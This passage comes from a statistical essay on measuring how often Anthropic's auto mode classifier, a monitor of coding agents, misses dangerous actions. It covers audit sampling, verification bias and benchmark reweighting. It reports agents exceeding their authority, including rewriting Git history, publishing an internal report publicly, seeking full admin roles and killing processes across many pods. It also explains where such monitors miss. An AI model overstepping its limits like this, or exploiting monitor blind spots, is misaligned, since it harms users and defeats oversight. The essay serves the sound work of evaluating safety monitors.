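The first assumption matters because two causal explanations can fit the same data. In one of the paper's examples, a model's error rises by the same amount whether the change began in the label or in the input, and only knowledge of the causal direction shows which one caused the rise. For auto mode, nobody has published a causal account of how requests lead to dangerous actions. The third assumption probably fails too. If Anthropic's 52 actions include no unreviewed ones, reweighting can't add them. The simple split into coverage and performance avoids this problem because the product's design sets the miss rate on unreviewed actions at 100%.

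Later methods relax some of these conditions. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) does not need detailed causal knowledge and adds confidence intervals, but it still requires overlapping inputs and leaves prevalence shift to future work. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the Shapley approach to models that outline structures in medical scans. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) uses game-theoretic attribution to extend the Oaxaca-Blinder idea to arbitrary models. However, *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that popular, more flexible replacements for the linear regression can attribute differences to the wrong variables.

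None of this would make an analysis of 52 private actions reliable. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a more useful idea for auto mode, which is to look for subgroups where performance fell especially far, since an average can hide them.

### The split by task family

The benchmark has four ready-made subgroups. Youden's J covers all actions here, reviewed or not.

| Task | Dangerous actions | Of these, unreviewed | FNR, all | FNR, reviewed | J |
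|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cancellation | 32 | 2 | 53% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Artifact cleanup | 84 | 49 | 93% | 83% | −0.18 |
| Branch cleanup | 22 | 0 | 77% | 77% | 0.03 |
| Service restart | 4 | 0 | 75% | 75% | −0.08 |
| All | 142 | 51 | 81% | 70% | −0.01 |

Nearly all of the coverage effect comes from artifact cleanup. Without that family, the FNR would be 64% (37 of 58) and the gap would be 47 points. Coverage would explain about 2 of those points, down from 20, and performance would explain 45, almost unchanged. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could therefore give a very different figure for coverage.

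On reviewed actions, the FNR is at least 50% in every family, so no single family accounts for the high rate. The 75% for service restarts means little by itself because it is three misses out of four.

Pooling the families hides the one where the system did better than chance. The overall J of −0.01 isn't an average of the four values above it, because a family's weight in the FNR differs from its weight in the FPR. Artifact cleanup has the most weight in the FNR because it supplies 59% of the dangerous actions, and job cancellation has the most weight in the FPR because it supplies 51% of the benign actions.

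Even the J of 0.36 for job cancellation is probably too high, because some of the unreviewed edits used to calculate it have doubtful labels. In the action log that Ji and colleagues published, the sessions with the vaguest job requests include seven edits to jobs outside the authorized set that the judge labeled benign without recording a target. Relabeling these seven as dangerous would lower J for job cancellation to 0.26 and raise the benchmark's overall FNR from 81.0% to 81.9%.

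The J for service restarts uses the corrected FPR of 32.5% (13 of 40), not the 29.5% that Ji and colleagues print.

### The split by risk and blast radius

Raising a task's risk level changed the error rates much as lowering a threshold would, unlike the gap between the two evaluations. The system blocked 14 of 132 actions (11%) in the development environment and 35 of 121 (29%) in production. The FNR fell from 88% to 75%, and the FPR rose from 9% to 35%. The rise in the FPR is better supported, because its two confidence intervals don't overlap, while those for the FNR do. Ji and colleagues suggest that in high-risk settings the system could ask the user to confirm an action instead of refusing it. That would make a mistaken block less disruptive, but it would not help the classifier distinguish the two classes.

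Blast radius is harder to interpret. The FNR was 94.4% for single-target requests and 77.6% for the broadest requests. Ji and colleagues write that the confidence intervals for these rates don't overlap, but they do, since the first runs from 83.3% to 100% and the second from 65.6% to 88.9%. The difference could still be real, because two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the interval widths puts the 17-point difference at a little over twice its standard error.

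Within families, however, the FNR shows little sign of a trend. For job cancellation, it was 57% for requests with one ticket number, 46% for a range and 58% for a range without "my". For artifact cleanup, it was at least 81% at every level. Ji and colleagues give no job-cancellation rate for requests that name the target, presumably because those produced no dangerous cancellations. If so, the 94.4% excludes job cancellation, the family with the lowest miss rate.

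Some labels at this level are also open to question. When the user names the one permitted object, an agent has little room to go beyond it, and in the rerun by Yang and colleagues Claude Code's agent never did. In the original log, the two most direct artifact requests of this kind led to three actions labeled dangerous. All three concerned only the artifact the user had named, and the judge objected to the method. In both sessions the agent wrote an audit record by hand, which may deserve a block for other reasons, but the user had authorized the deletion itself. All three actions were shell commands, so they count among the 64 reviewed misses. Removing them would lower the reviewed FNR only to 69%, but the log may contain others like them.

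### What the published figures cannot separate

The 44 points attributed to performance are what remains after subtracting coverage. Economists use a more cautious term, "unexplained", for the corresponding part of an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The 44 points combine at least four things: harder actions, a stricter definition of danger, errors by the judge, and any change Anthropic made to the classifier between the two evaluations. Kitagawa's formula could isolate the effect of harder actions if Anthropic published miss rates for each kind of action in its set, but the company has released only the overall rate.

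Yang and colleagues came closest to separating the causes. They added the permission rules to recorded requests, which cut the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier from 67% to 8%. But stating a rule makes the action easier to recognize as dangerous and also gives the label a basis that the original request often lacked. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from easier cases and how much from better-defined labels. It also included none of Anthropic's own actions.

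A fully crossed experiment would vary all four factors:

| Factor | As in Anthropic's evaluation | As in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | From employees' sessions | From the 128 tasks |
| Definition of "dangerous" | The user would have refused it | It affects an object outside the authorized set |
| Labeler | People | Claude Opus |
| Classifier | The version Anthropic tested | The version Ji and colleagues tested |

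This gives 16 combinations but only four sets of classifier runs, because changing the definition or the labeler only changes the labels. Averaging each factor's effect over the 24 possible orders of changing the factors would give its share of the gap in percentage points. The sample from employees' sessions would have to include actions that nobody flagged, since some of them would count as dangerous under the benchmark's definition. Someone would also have to write an answer key for each session. Each action would need several runs, because the classifier's decisions varied when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions. Each set would need about 100 dangerous actions to measure an FNR near 50% to within 10 percentage points.

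Only Anthropic has the sessions and the old versions of the classifier. But anyone could start with the definition, because Ji and colleagues published the actions and their labels. A panel of engineers could read the 64 reviewed misses and decide which actions they would have refused as the user. If they objected to only half of them, and to all 27 dangerous actions that the classifier blocked, the FNR on reviewed actions would fall from 70% to 54%. It would fall to 17% only if they accepted about 58 of the 64.

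## Measuring the false negative rate in production

The comparison so far has used 17% as the miss rate in production, but the real rate may be higher because all 52 actions behind that figure were ones someone had noticed. A better estimate needs a random sample of everything the classifier reviewed. Prevalence does matter here, because it determines how much work it takes to measure the false negative rate (FNR).

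### Why known dangerous actions are a biased sample

If people tend to overlook the same dangerous actions as the classifier, such as deleting a single file that belongs to a colleague, Anthropic's set contains too few misses. The bias depends on the probability that people record a dangerous action the classifier would miss, divided by the probability that they record one it would catch. Dividing the measured odds of a miss by this ratio gives the true odds.

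| Chance of recording a would-be miss, relative to a would-be catch | True FNR if the measured FNR is 17% |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 9% |
| Equal | 17% |
| Half | 29% |
| A quarter | 45% |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the ratio, but evidence from OpenAI suggests that employees overlook a good deal. OpenAI runs a monitor over its own staff's coding agents. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported and also found incidents that they had not. The monitor could still miss some incidents, because any that employees also overlooked would appear in neither count.

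Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. It arises in cancer screening because few patients with a normal test result have a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. An imaging test looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the test misses 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%.

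The standard correction, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, assumes that among patients with the same imaging result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. Cancer would then be present in two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal results, or 67, and an eighth of the 400 with normal results, or 50. The test therefore missed 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%. Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from the late 1970s, 26% of which had unrecognized verification bias.

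The Begg–Greenes correction works only if nothing but the test result influenced who had a biopsy. At Anthropic, actions were reviewed only if a person or a monitoring system flagged them, so there is no sample of unflagged actions from which to extrapolate. The 17% is too low only to the extent that the people and the classifier miss the same things.

That overlap would be largest if the flags came from a model similar to the classifier. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the same problem in medicine, called incorporation bias, in which the results of the test under study are used to help decide who counts as ill, making the test seem more accurate than it is. Anthropic does not say what produced the flags.

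The 17% would be too high if misses were more likely than catches to reach the dataset. Incident reports can cause this, because people complain when an action destroys something, but an agent usually works around a block without anyone looking into it. A collection of incidents from sessions in auto mode would consist entirely of misses, however good the classifier was. People discovered some of the 52 actions only after the fact, so a human reviewer may already have missed them, and they may be harder than average to catch. I still expect the 17% to be too low, but I can't confirm that from the published account.

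### The cost of a random sample

In a random sample, an action's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed it. But if 0.1% of reviewed actions are dangerous, finding 52 dangerous ones takes about 52,000 labels. At two minutes each, that is about ten months of full-time work for one person. The 95% interval for the FNR would still run from about 9% to 30%, as it does for Anthropic's set. Measuring an FNR of 17% to within five percentage points would take about 217 dangerous actions, or about 217,000 labels.

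Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the general rule. The number of labels needed is proportional to

FNR × (1 − FNR) / (w² × p),

where w is the desired precision and p is the prevalence. Making dangerous actions ten times rarer makes the measurement ten times as expensive. The formula for accuracy has no such p in it, which may be one reason teams report accuracy even where it is nearly useless.

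### Sampling by stratum

An auditor can do better by dividing the actions into groups, or strata, and labeling a larger share of the suspicious ones. To correct for this uneven sampling, the auditor weights each labeled action by the inverse of its probability of selection. If the auditor labels one action in ten from a stratum, each labeled action counts as ten.

Einhauser and colleagues used this design in their study of COVID-19 antibody tests. They ran the slow reference test on 430 of the 432 people who tested positive on any of three antibody tests, but on only 426 of the 3,753 who tested negative on all three. Each of those 426 people therefore represented about nine people who tested negative.

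Auto mode's two stages provide ready-made strata. Here is an invented audit of 1,000,000 reviewed actions, in which the stages flag and block roughly the same shares of actions as in Anthropic's tests:

| Stratum | Actions | Labeled | Found dangerous | Weight | Estimated dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 5,000 | 500 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Flagged by the fast filter, cleared by the reasoning stage | 80,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 80 | 400 |
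| Cleared by the fast filter | 915,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 305 | 305 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,500 | 86 | | 1,505 |

The classifier allowed an estimated 705 of 1,505 dangerous actions, an FNR of 47%. Without the weights, the FNR would be 6 in 86, or 7%. The Begg–Greenes correction uses the same arithmetic as the weighted estimate. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for patients who have had several screening tests, which is similar to the two stages these actions passed through.

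The estimate depends heavily on one action. If the auditor had not drawn the single dangerous action that the fast filter cleared, the estimated FNR would be 400/1,200, or 33%. But a sample without such misses would not prove that there were none among the unsampled actions. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 3,000 labels that is 0.1%, or about 915 more misses among the 915,000 actions, so the FNR could be as high as 62%.

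Even the figure of 915 possible misses is right only if the labelers recognize every dangerous action they see. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) assume that human reviewers catch only 80% of flaws when planning their sample sizes. If the same rate applies to the labelers here, the 915 possible misses become about 1,140.

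Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in medicine. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. In their simulations, a study of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had the definitive test was about as precise as a study of 100 patients who all had it.

### Where the labels should go

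In the invented audit, most of the variance in the estimated FNR comes from actions that were cleared, with 72% from those the fast filter cleared and 24% from those the reasoning stage cleared. Blocked actions contribute only about 4%, although they are the natural place to start an audit because dangerous actions are easiest to find there. Of the labeled actions, 16% of the blocked ones are dangerous, compared with 0.03% of those the fast filter cleared.

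The statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule for dividing a fixed number of labels minimizes the variance of the estimate by giving more labels to strata that are larger or more varied. Adapted to the FNR, the rule would assign about 300 of the 4,500 labels to blocked actions, 1,060 to those the reasoning stage cleared and 3,140 to those the fast filter cleared, which is close to the division in the table. If the auditor instead labeled 3,000 blocked actions and 500 that the fast filter had cleared, they would have an 85% chance of finding nothing dangerous among the 500.

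Most of the labeling should therefore go to the largest stratum, where the auditor expects to find almost no misses. This is hard to justify to whoever pays for the labels, but each miss found there represents hundreds of others in the estimate.

Even with the best division of labels among the strata, the standard error of the 47% estimate is about 13 percentage points, compared with 19 for a simple random sample of the same size. Measuring the FNR to within ten points would take about 27,500 labels with these strata and 64,000 without them.

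Mohl and colleagues ran into this problem with AI scanners they built to search agents' transcripts for flaws in benchmarks. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and they weighted the results. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to measure what share the scanners caught, but found that number hard to reach. One scanner, which looks for broken tools, caught an estimated 74% of those flaws, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%.

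A few details of the procedure can spoil such an audit:

- The selection within each stratum has to be random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what labels establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. If the auditor had picked the 4,500 actions by hand, the labels would prove only that there were at least 6 misses and 80 catches.
- Labelers should not know what the classifier decided. Pavlou and colleagues warn that people who know a test was positive search harder for signs of disease. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look better.
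- Several people should check any dangerous action found among those the fast filter cleared, since a single false label there would add 305 misses.
- Unreviewed edits inside the project need a stratum of their own if the audit is to cover the whole system.

### Using a model to choose the actions

Two yes-or-no answers sort the actions into only three groups. A numerical suspicion score would let the auditor vary the sampling probability more finely. In importance sampling, the auditor picks each action with a probability that rises with its score, and again weights it by the inverse of that probability. For auto mode, the score could be the probability that the fast filter's model assigns to "yes".

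Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the selection probabilities as labels come in. They tested it on several tasks, including matching records across two databases, where there was one matching pair for every 1,075 non-matching pairs. They estimated F1, which depends partly on the share of true matches that a classifier finds. Random and stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favored likely matches. Where the classes were more balanced, the simpler methods were competitive.

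*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines scores with strata. On a proprietary dataset where a classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, using both with 500 labels reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate by a factor of 6.3 relative to random sampling, compared with 2.6 for strata alone and 4.2 for scores alone. With 2,500 labels, the combination was no better than scores alone. On a small breast cancer dataset, where the scores predicted the errors poorly, importance sampling alone did no better than random sampling.

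Poor scores are a serious risk for auto mode because the classifier gives its lowest scores to the dangerous actions it considers harmless. Suppose the auditor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such an action. Most audits would not pick it, and their estimates would be too low. An audit that did pick it would add 10,000 misses to its estimate. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample at random. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest this for a different purpose, so that the labels can be reused to estimate other measures. Another safeguard is to take the scores from a different model, preferably one that can read the tool outputs hidden from the classifier.

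Active testing trains or prompts a second model to predict which labels would be most informative. It can make an audit look more precise than it is. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% of the time. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses strata and approximates Neyman's rule. An auditor can't apply the rule exactly before labeling anything because it depends on how much results vary within each stratum.

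*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes finding hidden failures from estimating how common they are. A team that mainly wants new examples of misses, to improve the classifier, should review the actions it most suspects are misses. But unless it records each action's chance of selection, the resulting collection will be biased in the same way as the 52.

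### Using a model to label the actions

A model judge can label all 915,000 actions that the fast filter cleared, which people can't. Prediction-powered inference then uses a random sample of human labels to correct the judge's total:

estimated share = judge's share − average of (judge's label − human label),

where a label is 1 for dangerous and 0 for benign. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased however unreliable the judge is. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it doesn't require the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

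For rare classes, though, the method can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of dangerous actions and 99.9% of benign ones. Among the 915,000 actions, it would flag about 275 of the 305 dangerous ones and about 915 benign ones. Each disagreement between the judge and the human labels in a human-labeled sample of 3,000 moves the estimate by 305 actions, and disagreements are about three times as common as dangerous actions. The standard error would be about 540 actions, compared with 305 if the auditor ignored the judge. A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the judge less weight when it helps less.

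The same judge is more useful for choosing what people should label. It flags about 1,190 actions, so people could check all of them and find the 275 misses. That would leave about 1,800 labels for the other 914,000 actions. Only about 30 of those are dangerous, so people would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with up to about 1,500 further misses. The audit would give a precise FNR only if independent evidence showed that the judge overlooks very little.

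*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. An auditor who uses the first labels to choose which actions to label next needs one of the newer prediction-powered methods that allow for this.

### How common overreach is in production

The 0.1% prevalence is invented because no company appears to have published the share of its agents' actions that go beyond what users authorized.

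*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study. It used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. In 10.2% of these episodes, or about 8 per 100 sessions, the agent had gone beyond the scope of the request. Many of these were not dangerous. For example, an agent might have changed code when the developer had only asked a question. However, some unauthorized destructive commands fall into a separate category, violations of an explicit constraint, which accounts for 38.3% of episodes.

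Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. Tang and colleagues counted only what the developer objected to in the conversation, so their figures have the same weakness as the 52 actions.

These figures can be converted very roughly to a rate per action. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted about 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 command-line sessions, or 59 per session. If all 20,574 sessions averaged the same number, there was one episode of overreach per 740 tool calls, or 0.14%. This suggests the invented 0.1% is not absurd, but the true share of dangerous actions could be much lower, because most overreach is harmless, or higher, because developers don't notice or mention everything.

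Other production figures have different denominators again:

| Figure | Share of what | Why it is not the prevalence of dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% rejected by users of Claude Code | Permission prompts | People reject prompts for other reasons and approve dangerous ones |
| About 10% with at least one block, at the payroll company Gusto | Sessions | Some blocks are mistaken, and misses don't count |
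| Under 0.01% with a moderate-severity alert, at OpenAI | Monitored coding trajectories | Many alerts came from deliberate tests, and the monitor may miss cases |

Anthropic published the first two figures in August 2026. The third comes from SecurityBrief New Zealand's report of about 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of trajectories. The unit of measurement can change a figure greatly. For example, if a classifier blocks 0.4% of actions and the blocks are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions will contain a block.

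### Anthropic's review of flagged sessions

The production figure that looks most like a miss rate comes from the same announcement. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm (7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database) and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

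The 2.4% is a share of flagged sessions, not of dangerous actions, so it is not an FNR. Suppose there were 1,000 flagged auto mode sessions, and the classifier missed one dangerous action in each of 24 of them. If it had blocked another 24 dangerous actions in the flagged sessions, its FNR there would be 50%. If it had blocked another 216, its FNR would be 10%. The published figure would be 2.4% in both cases. It is closer to a false omission rate, counted by session and restricted to sessions already flagged as suspicious.

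The comparison between the two modes also depends on what the pipeline flags, which Anthropic doesn't describe. If a block by the classifier can trigger a flag, the auto mode group would include many sessions where the block had already prevented harm, which by itself would lower the group's percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Suppose, nevertheless, that agents attempted seriously harmful actions equally often in both groups. Auto mode would then have let through 38% as many as the manual reviewers did. If those reviewers approved 86% of such actions, as the paid testers did with planted commands, auto mode's FNR would be about 33%. That is between Anthropic's 17% and the benchmark's 70%, but it rests on too many assumptions to count as a measurement. To measure the FNR, Anthropic would have to use the same two scales to grade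 the actions that auto mode blocked and a random sample of the sessions that its pipeline never flagged.

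## Reweighting a stress test and reporting the result

A random audit of production is expensive, so a team that already has a stress test may want to use it to calculate a production false negative rate (FNR). Two corrections for a test set that differs from real use are often confused. A prevalence correction changes the balance between dangerous and benign actions. It can update precision and the expected number of alarms, but it never changes the FNR. A case-mix correction changes the proportion of each kind of dangerous action, which can change the FNR. But on the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, no choice of proportions among the four task families brings the FNR near 17%.

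### Correcting for prevalence

If the team knows the new prevalence, it only has to reweight the classes. Flores and colleagues weight each positive example by the new prevalence divided by the old one, and each negative example by the same ratio for the negative class. Reweighting the benchmark from 56% dangerous to a hypothetical 0.1% would make each of the 142 dangerous actions count as about 0.0018 of an action, and each of the 111 benign ones as about 2.28.

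| | Benchmark, 56% dangerous | Reweighted to 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Precision | 55% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 46% | 80% |

The weight of 0.0018 applies to both the 115 misses and all 142 dangerous actions, so it cancels out of the miss rate. Reweighting nearly doubles accuracy, even though auto mode's decisions are the same.

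Usually nobody knows the production prevalence, and the team has to estimate it from actions without labels. The simplest method, the adjusted count, is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the classifier in place of the judge. If p is the prevalence,

p = (share blocked − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

If auto mode blocked 0.5% of the actions in a stream, Anthropic's published error rates would imply a prevalence of about 0.12%. That estimate is fragile because the published FPR of 0.4% is based on about 40 blocked calls, and if the true FPR were 0.5%, the estimated prevalence would be zero.

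Lipton and colleagues extend the idea to any number of classes with a method called black-box shift estimation. The analyst uses labeled data to measure how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, counts its answers on the new data, and solves a set of linear equations for the new class proportions. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but its answers must differ between classes. The more similar its answers are for two classes, the larger the error in the estimate can be.

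A classifier that gives probabilities allows a more precise method. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use expectation maximization (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on each other. For two classes the steps are:

1. Start with the prevalence in the labeled data as the estimate for the new data.
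2. Multiply each new action's odds of being dangerous by the estimated prevalence odds in the new data, divided by the prevalence odds in the labeled data.
3. Convert the odds back to probabilities and average them. The average is the new estimate of prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Saerens and colleagues tested this on a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new data, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and the adjusted count estimated it at 18.1%, averaged over ten runs. Using the adjusted probabilities raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%.

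The accuracy improved because the adjusted probabilities changed the classifier's decisions, much as a new threshold would. The corrected classifier can therefore have a different FNR from the original, but that FNR doesn't measure how often the original misses dangerous actions in production.

### Why this cannot produce a production miss rate

All three methods assume a pure prevalence shift, which leaves the classifier's error rates unchanged. They take the FNR as a known input, so a team that starts with the benchmark's 81% will end with 81%.

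The assumption can also be tested here without labels from production. Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the benchmark's dangerous actions and 19.8% of its benign ones. If production differed from the benchmark only in prevalence, auto mode would block between 19.0% and 19.8% of production actions, whatever the prevalence. But it blocked only about 0.4% of Anthropic's 10,000 real tool calls. Putting 0.4% into the adjusted count with the benchmark's error rates gives an impossible prevalence of about 2,400%. The figure is so large partly because the formula divides by a number close to zero, but that division doesn't explain the gap between 19% and 0.4%.

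Later usage data fit the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto contained a block. If auto mode had a 20% chance of blocking each state-changing action independently, a session with ten such actions would have an 89% chance of containing at least one block.

Many applications have no such easy check. González and colleagues point out that, in practice, it is difficult to ensure or verify that the distribution within each class stays unchanged. In their experiments, methods that handled prevalence shift well did not necessarily handle other kinds of shift, and no method handled all of them.

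Usher-Smith and colleagues use a hypothetical doctor considering a test for bacterial infections to show how correcting for prevalence can mislead. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people from its orthopedic clinic, and found that the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with symptoms of infection have a bacterial infection. Correcting for that prevalence, he would conclude that a patient with a positive result has a 78% chance of being infected. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lower the chance to 50% at the same prevalence. The doctor's arithmetic was right, but he used error rates measured on people too unlike his own patients.

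### Correcting for case mix

The usual way to correct for case mix is to reweight by stratum:

1. Divide the dangerous actions into strata that an analyst can recognize in both datasets without knowing what the classifier decided.
2. Estimate each stratum's share of the dangerous actions in production, for example from a random audit.
3. Multiply each stratum's FNR on the benchmark by its production share, and add up the results.
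4. Report the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted actions that would give about the same precision.

If stratum k has a production share w and contains n dangerous benchmark actions, then

effective sample size = 1 / (sum over strata of w² / n).

The result is valid only if the classifier misses the same share of each stratum in production as on the benchmark, and every kind of dangerous action in production also occurs in the benchmark.

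Nobody has published the production shares of the benchmark's four task families, so the mixes below are invented, apart from the benchmark's own.

| Mix of dangerous actions | FNR | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | 81.0% | 142 |
| Equal shares | 74.6% | 47 |
| 70% job cancellation, 10% each of the others | 61.7% | 54 |
| Job cancellation only | 53.1% | 32 |

With equal shares, the 142 actions have an effective sample size of only 47, because the four dangerous service restarts receive a quarter of the weight. Those four actions contribute about three-quarters of the variance. The 95% interval for the 74.6% estimate is roughly 62% to 87%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the similarity among actions from the same prompt.

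No mix of the four families can give less than the 53.1% for job cancellation, because a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. For the actions that the classifier reviewed, the possible range is 50% to 83%. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference from Anthropic's figure either, because the 95% interval for job cancellation is about 36% to 69%, entirely above that figure's interval of 9% to 30%.

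This lower limit applies to these four strata, and finer ones could have lower rates. In the extreme case, an analyst could put the 27 blocked actions in their own stratum, give it 83% of the weight and get a miss rate of exactly 17%. That result would be meaningless because the classifier's own decisions defined the strata. Analysts should therefore fix the strata before looking at the error rates.

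Strata can also be too coarse. The classifier might miss each narrow kind of action equally often in both datasets and still have different FNRs on a broad family, because the mix of kinds within the family differs. Covariate shift has a similar weakness, since it generally no longer holds once an analyst discards detail about each case. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that a pure prevalence shift does still hold, which is why the adjusted count needs no detail about an action beyond whether the classifier blocked it.

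For example, Anthropic describes an agent in one of its long-running sessions that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units a cluster uses to run software. An analyst might well classify that as job cancellation. But it is much easier to recognize as dangerous than canceling one job whose name resembles the user's own, so the benchmark's 53% would be a poor estimate for it.

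### When the benchmark lacks whole kinds of action

If the FNR in production is about 17%, many of the dangerous actions there must be easier to catch than those on the benchmark. To calculate the minimum share, suppose that all the production actions resembling the benchmark's were job cancellations, the family with the lowest FNR (53%), and that the classifier caught every dangerous action of other kinds. The benchmark's kinds could then make up at most 17/53, or 32%, of the dangerous actions in production, so at least two-thirds would have to be other kinds. Even if the true FNR were 30%, the top of Anthropic's interval, that minimum would be 44%.

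The benchmark was never meant to cover everything. Ji and colleagues restricted it to agents that exceed the scope of a request, and left out data leaks and hidden instructions from outsiders. They count more than 20 rules for what the classifier should block, in four categories:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security
- crossing trust boundaries
- bypassing review or affecting other people

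These rules would make better strata than the four task families, because they apply to production as well as to tests.

The benchmark has no tasks like two other incidents that Anthropic reports from inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both, but Anthropic chose them as examples of success, so they don't provide a miss rate.

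One option is to collect actions of the missing kinds. Fifty dangerous actions in a stratum would be enough to measure an FNR near 50% to within about 14 percentage points, so ten strata would take 500 dangerous actions. Each stratum would also need benign actions that resemble the dangerous ones, or the measured FPR would be too low.

The other option is to report bounds. Suppose the benchmark covers a share s of the dangerous actions in production and the classifier misses a share r of those. The overall FNR then lies between s × r, if the classifier never misses the uncovered kinds, and s × r + (1 − s), if it always does. With the 70.3% from the reviewed actions as r, the bounds are:

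| Share of production's dangerous actions that the benchmark covers | Lowest possible FNR | Highest possible FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 97% |
| 50% | 35% | 85% |
| 90% | 63% | 73% |

The distance between the bounds is always 1 − s, the share of dangerous actions that nobody has tested. Bounds as wide as 7% to 97% have little practical use, but they show how much an exact figure would depend on guesswork. A team could narrow the bounds by assuming, say, that the classifier misses 5% to 20% of the uncovered actions, as long as the team states that assumption. At 50% coverage, the range would then be 38% to 45%.

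### Models in which prevalence and case mix both change

Reweighting by stratum requires some labels from production to estimate the shares. Several researchers have tried to avoid needing these labels by modeling changes in prevalence and features together.

In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) propose a model of distribution shift called sparse joint shift. It allows the class proportions and the distribution of a few features to change, but assumes that the remaining features keep the same distribution for any given class and values of those few. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but those who leave in any one state look much as they did before. For an action classifier, task family could take the place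 of state, and the assumption would then be nearly the same as the one used in reweighting by stratum.

Chen and colleagues' method searches for weights that depend only on the class and a few features and make the labeled examples resemble the unlabeled new data. It then calculates the model's performance on the weighted examples. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. It can identify the shift only if the unchanged features differ enough between the classes.

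Tasche describes a simple version for strata, which applies the adjusted count within each stratum and combines the results. In principle, this would give the production shares without any labels. Auto mode's own decisions are too uninformative for this method, because the adjusted count divides by Youden's J in each stratum. On branch cleanup J was 0.03, so an error of one percentage point in the share blocked would change the estimated prevalence by more than 30 points. The team would need a second classifier that can tell the two classes apart. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) presents a related model in which many features can define the strata.

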